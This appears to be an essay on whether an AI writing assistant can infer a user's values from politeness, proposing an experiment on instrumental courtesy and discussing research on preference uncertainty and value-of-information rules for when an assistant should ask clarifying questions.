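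Gröner and Chiou also ran the task with GPT-4o as the editor. Its edited summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, while people's averaged 88, and both learning methods improved after a single edit. Tests with simulated users may therefore overstate how much an assistant can learn from real edits.

An objection such as "That's too harsh, he's had a bad month" is clearer evidence than a deletion because it gives a reason, and the reason concerns the contractor. But the client can only object to a harsh draft if the assistant writes one, and some clients would send it without reading it closely. It is safer to show a gentle and a firm version side by side and let the client choose.

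The client can also state a preference, for example "Keep my letters civil, even when people are late." *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for caution about such statements. In the study, 50 people repeatedly chose which of two emails they would rather have AI help with. They ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it didn't predict their choices, while the effort of writing the email did. Weights based on their rankings predicted 57.7 percent of choices, compared with 61.3 percent for weights based on what they chose.

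This gap is small, and participants ranked effort almost as highly as urgency. They were also explaining *why* they wanted help, which is harder than saying what they wanted. A client can be wrong about her reasons for wanting a civil letter and still want one. She is also entitled to decide how an assistant writes in her name, so the assistant should follow a clear instruction even if her past behaviour suggests she would prefer something else. General claims like "I treat everyone with respect" deserve less weight, because nearly everybody would make them.

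### Courtesy that costs something

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how employers can infer a worker's ability from their education, even if it taught them nothing useful. This works if education takes less effort for able workers, so that only they find the higher salary worth it. Courtesy could reveal a norm in the same way if it required a sacrifice that people who hold the norm would make and others wouldn't.

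Saying "please" to a chatbot costs almost nothing. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that impolite prompts to GPT-4 led to answers about 14 tokens longer, so polite prompts cost $0.000168 less each. Other experiments found longer answers to polite prompts, but the difference in cost is trivial either way, and most people who use a chat app don't pay by the token.

Courtesy to people can take much more money or time than courtesy to an assistant. A client might pay a struggling contractor early, or spend an hour writing a kind rejection to someone whose bid she turned down. But she might also pay early because she expects a discount in return, so a sacrifice rules out self-interest only if it exceeds what she hopes to gain. The same payment is also easier for a rich client than for a poor one, so it reveals less about the rich client's values. Occasions for such sacrifices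 are rare, and an assistant may know someone for a year without seeing one.

Users sometimes thank a chatbot when they have nothing left to gain from it. Schneider and colleagues found that users who thanked the chatbot typically did so in their last message. A few may hope that an assistant with a memory will treat them better next time, but habit and principle are more likely explanations. Thanks are therefore better evidence than an opening "please" that a user isn't just after a good answer, though they aren't evidence of how the user treats contractors.

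If a user stays polite after learning that politeness doesn't improve answers, that is useful evidence for the same reason. Users rarely learn this from their own chats, but researchers could tell them.

### An experiment to measure instrumental tone

Researchers could recruit users who agree to share their messages, tell a random half that tone doesn't affect accuracy, and compare the two groups' messages over the following weeks. No one appears to have published such a study. Cen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a music player, looking at likes and listening time. In another experiment, described in Scientific American, researchers told each participant either that a mental health chatbot had no motives, that it was empathetic or that it was manipulative. All of them used the same chatbot, but most had the kind of experience they had been led to expect.

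The message has to be true, so researchers couldn't say that tone has no effect, because Elsweiler and colleagues found that a user's style changes how long and informative replies are. They could say that being polite or rude makes little difference, on average, to whether an answer is correct. The control group would get an equally long message about something else, such as keyboard shortcuts. Comparing users only with their own earlier prompts would be misleading, because politeness to an AI fades over a session anyway, as it did in the experiment that Mehta and colleagues summarise.

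The experiment would have to be large if it included everyone, because only 5.6 percent of conversations are polite, according to Shao and colleagues. The table below gives the number of users needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. It assumes that each user has one conversation, and that everyone who is polite only to get better answers believes the message and stops being polite. The last column covers users the researchers choose for their past politeness, and assumes that 80 percent of their conversations would be polite without the message.

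| Share of courtesy that is instrumental | Users per group, all users | Users per group, polite users only |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 290,000 | about 4,500 |
| 20% | about 6,000 | about 120 |
| 30% | about 2,500 | about 55 |

Recruiting polite users is the better plan. If only half of the instrumental users believed the message, the drop would be half as large and the groups would need to be about four times the size. Researchers should therefore ask participants later whether they believed it. They should also ask whether participants now think other people are less polite to AI, because that belief alone could make someone who was following a social norm less polite.

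The experiment should also measure how participants treat people. Both groups could write to a human support agent or a tradesman who is running late, and raters who don't know which group wrote each message could judge its tone. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* argues that it is unclear whether behaviour towards AI assistants affects how users treat people. If the informed group became ruder to people too, that would be a good reason not to give millions of users the same information.

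If courtesy to the chatbot fell by, say, 30 percent while manners towards people stayed the same, that would support the concern that assistants mistake tactics for values. The support would be stronger if the remaining courtesy was a better predictor of how participants treat people than courtesy in the control group, since this would mean that tactical courtesy had obscured a real connection.

The worry about tactics would look exaggerated if informed users believed the message and stayed as polite as before. It would also matter less if tone towards the chatbot already predicted manners towards people well in the control group, because an assistant could then rely on tone whatever the user's reasons. If courtesy stayed the same but didn't predict how people treat others, tone would still be poor evidence, though tactics wouldn't be the reason. If participants didn't believe the message,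 an unchanged tone wouldn't show whether their courtesy was tactical.

### Keeping a conclusion uncertain

Until somebody runs such an experiment, an assistant has to record what it thinks about a user without treating guesses as facts. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) classify a preference as established if the user has stated it and nothing contradicts it, uncertain if the evidence is partial or ambiguous, and revised if newer evidence has replaced it. By this definition, no number of polite prompts can establish that a client wants gentle letters, because she hasn't said so.

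They also asked people which kind of reply they preferred in 500 dialogues across five languages, with three people judging each. These are the shares that chose each kind:

| What the assistant does | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Confirms that the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
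| Hedges by offering options | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Changes course to fit the new evidence | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

People clearly want an assistant to act on an established preference but not on an uncertain one. When a preference is uncertain, they have no strong favourite among asking, confirming and hedging. In the contractor example, the assistant could hedge by offering a gentle and a firm draft. If the client once said she likes gentle letters, the missed deadline makes that preference less certain, so the assistant could confirm that it still applies.

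Dey and colleagues then tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, on about 25,000 turns of simulated conversation. When the models wrote their own replies, they chose a suitable approach 83 percent of the time for established preferences, but only 37 percent for uncertain ones and 48 percent for revised ones. Their usual mistake was to act on the old preference. They did much better when picking from ready-made replies, reaching 82 percent for uncertain preferences. They could also nearly always carry out an approach the researchers specified. The models thus seem able to recognise when they should ask, but often fail to.

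Adding instructions and examples to prompts didn't reliably fix this. It made models more cautious about established preferences as well as uncertain ones, so they began to hedge when they should have acted. Training worked better. In four open models, ordinary training raised the share of suitable approaches from 48 to 55.5 percent, and adding a reward for matching the model's internal choice of approach to people's preferences raised it to 65.5 percent. However, language models simulated the users and judged the free-form replies, so real clients might be easier or harder to satisfy.

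### When to ask

People accept questions about uncertain preferences, but an assistant can't ask about everything it is unsure of. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method for asking only when the answer is likely to be worth the trouble. The assistant lists several things the user might want and estimates how likely each is. It then works out how much each possible answer to a question would improve its next action, and subtracts a penalty for asking. If the result is better than acting immediately, it asks. The idea of valuing information by how much it improves decisions goes back to work by Howard, Raiffa and Schlaifer in the 1960s.

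A simpler system would keep asking questions until it was fairly certain, even about things that don't affect what it does. If the assistant would write the contractor a civil letter no matter why the client said "please", asking her why would waste her time.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions and on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. In the cooking tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than a system that always asked. On the ambiguous questions, ordinary reasoning models rarely asked for clarification, and generally asked less when they reasoned for longer. Together with the results of Dey and colleagues, this suggests that current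 assistants tend to ask too little by default.

A simple version of the rule is enough for the contractor. Suppose a wrong tone costs the client *L* in time and trouble, a question costs her *c*, and her answer settles the matter. If the assistant is right with probability *p*, acting on its guess costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average, so it should ask when

*c* < (1 − *p*)*L*

In the earlier example, a "please" made the assistant 83 percent sure of the norm if nobody used the word as a tactic, and 58 percent sure if half of all users did:

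| How sure the assistant is | Ask if the question costs less than | If a wrong tone costs a minute | If a wrong tone costs an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 0.17*L* | 10 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 58% | 0.42*L* | 25 seconds | 25 minutes |

If the client reads the draft and can fix its tone in a minute, a question that takes her 15 seconds is worth asking when the assistant is 58 percent sure of the right tone, but not when it is 83 percent sure. If the assistant sends the letter itself and a bad one takes an hour to repair, it should ask in both cases. Overestimating how much "please" reveals therefore changes the decision only when answering a question takes between 17 and 42 percent as long as fixing a mistake.

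The client's answer may be wrong, because people sometimes misjudge what they want. If answers are right 95 percent of the time, the limits fall to 0.12*L* and 0.37*L*. If they are right 83 percent of the time, an assistant that is already 83 percent sure gains nothing by asking. But one answer can apply to several letters. If it prevents the same mistake in five of them, the assistant that is 83 percent sure should ask whenever the trouble of asking is less than 0.85*L*.

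REVOIR also asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct its mistakes afterwards. An assistant could likewise show the client a draft to correct. But the simulated users usually corrected any answer that wasn't what they wanted, while Röttger and colleagues' writers kept most of the AI's wording. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that REVOIR also coped with an inattentive simulated user, but they haven't tested it with real people. An assistant should rely on corrections only if the client reads its drafts.

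Questions can also annoy people. Xuan and colleagues cite research in which repeated, badly timed interruptions led people to distrust an assistant's suggestions or turn them off. The cost *c* must therefore include irritation as well as time, and it probably rises with each question. It also differs between people, since some want an assistant to check every purchase over $50 and others would find that irritating.

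The assistant may only need to ask the client, "Should I just ask the contractor for a new date, or also mention the final invoice?" She can answer in a few seconds without explaining her views on courtesy. If she leaves the invoice out, the assistant can record that as her choice for this contractor and this delay, and ask again if he misses the next date.
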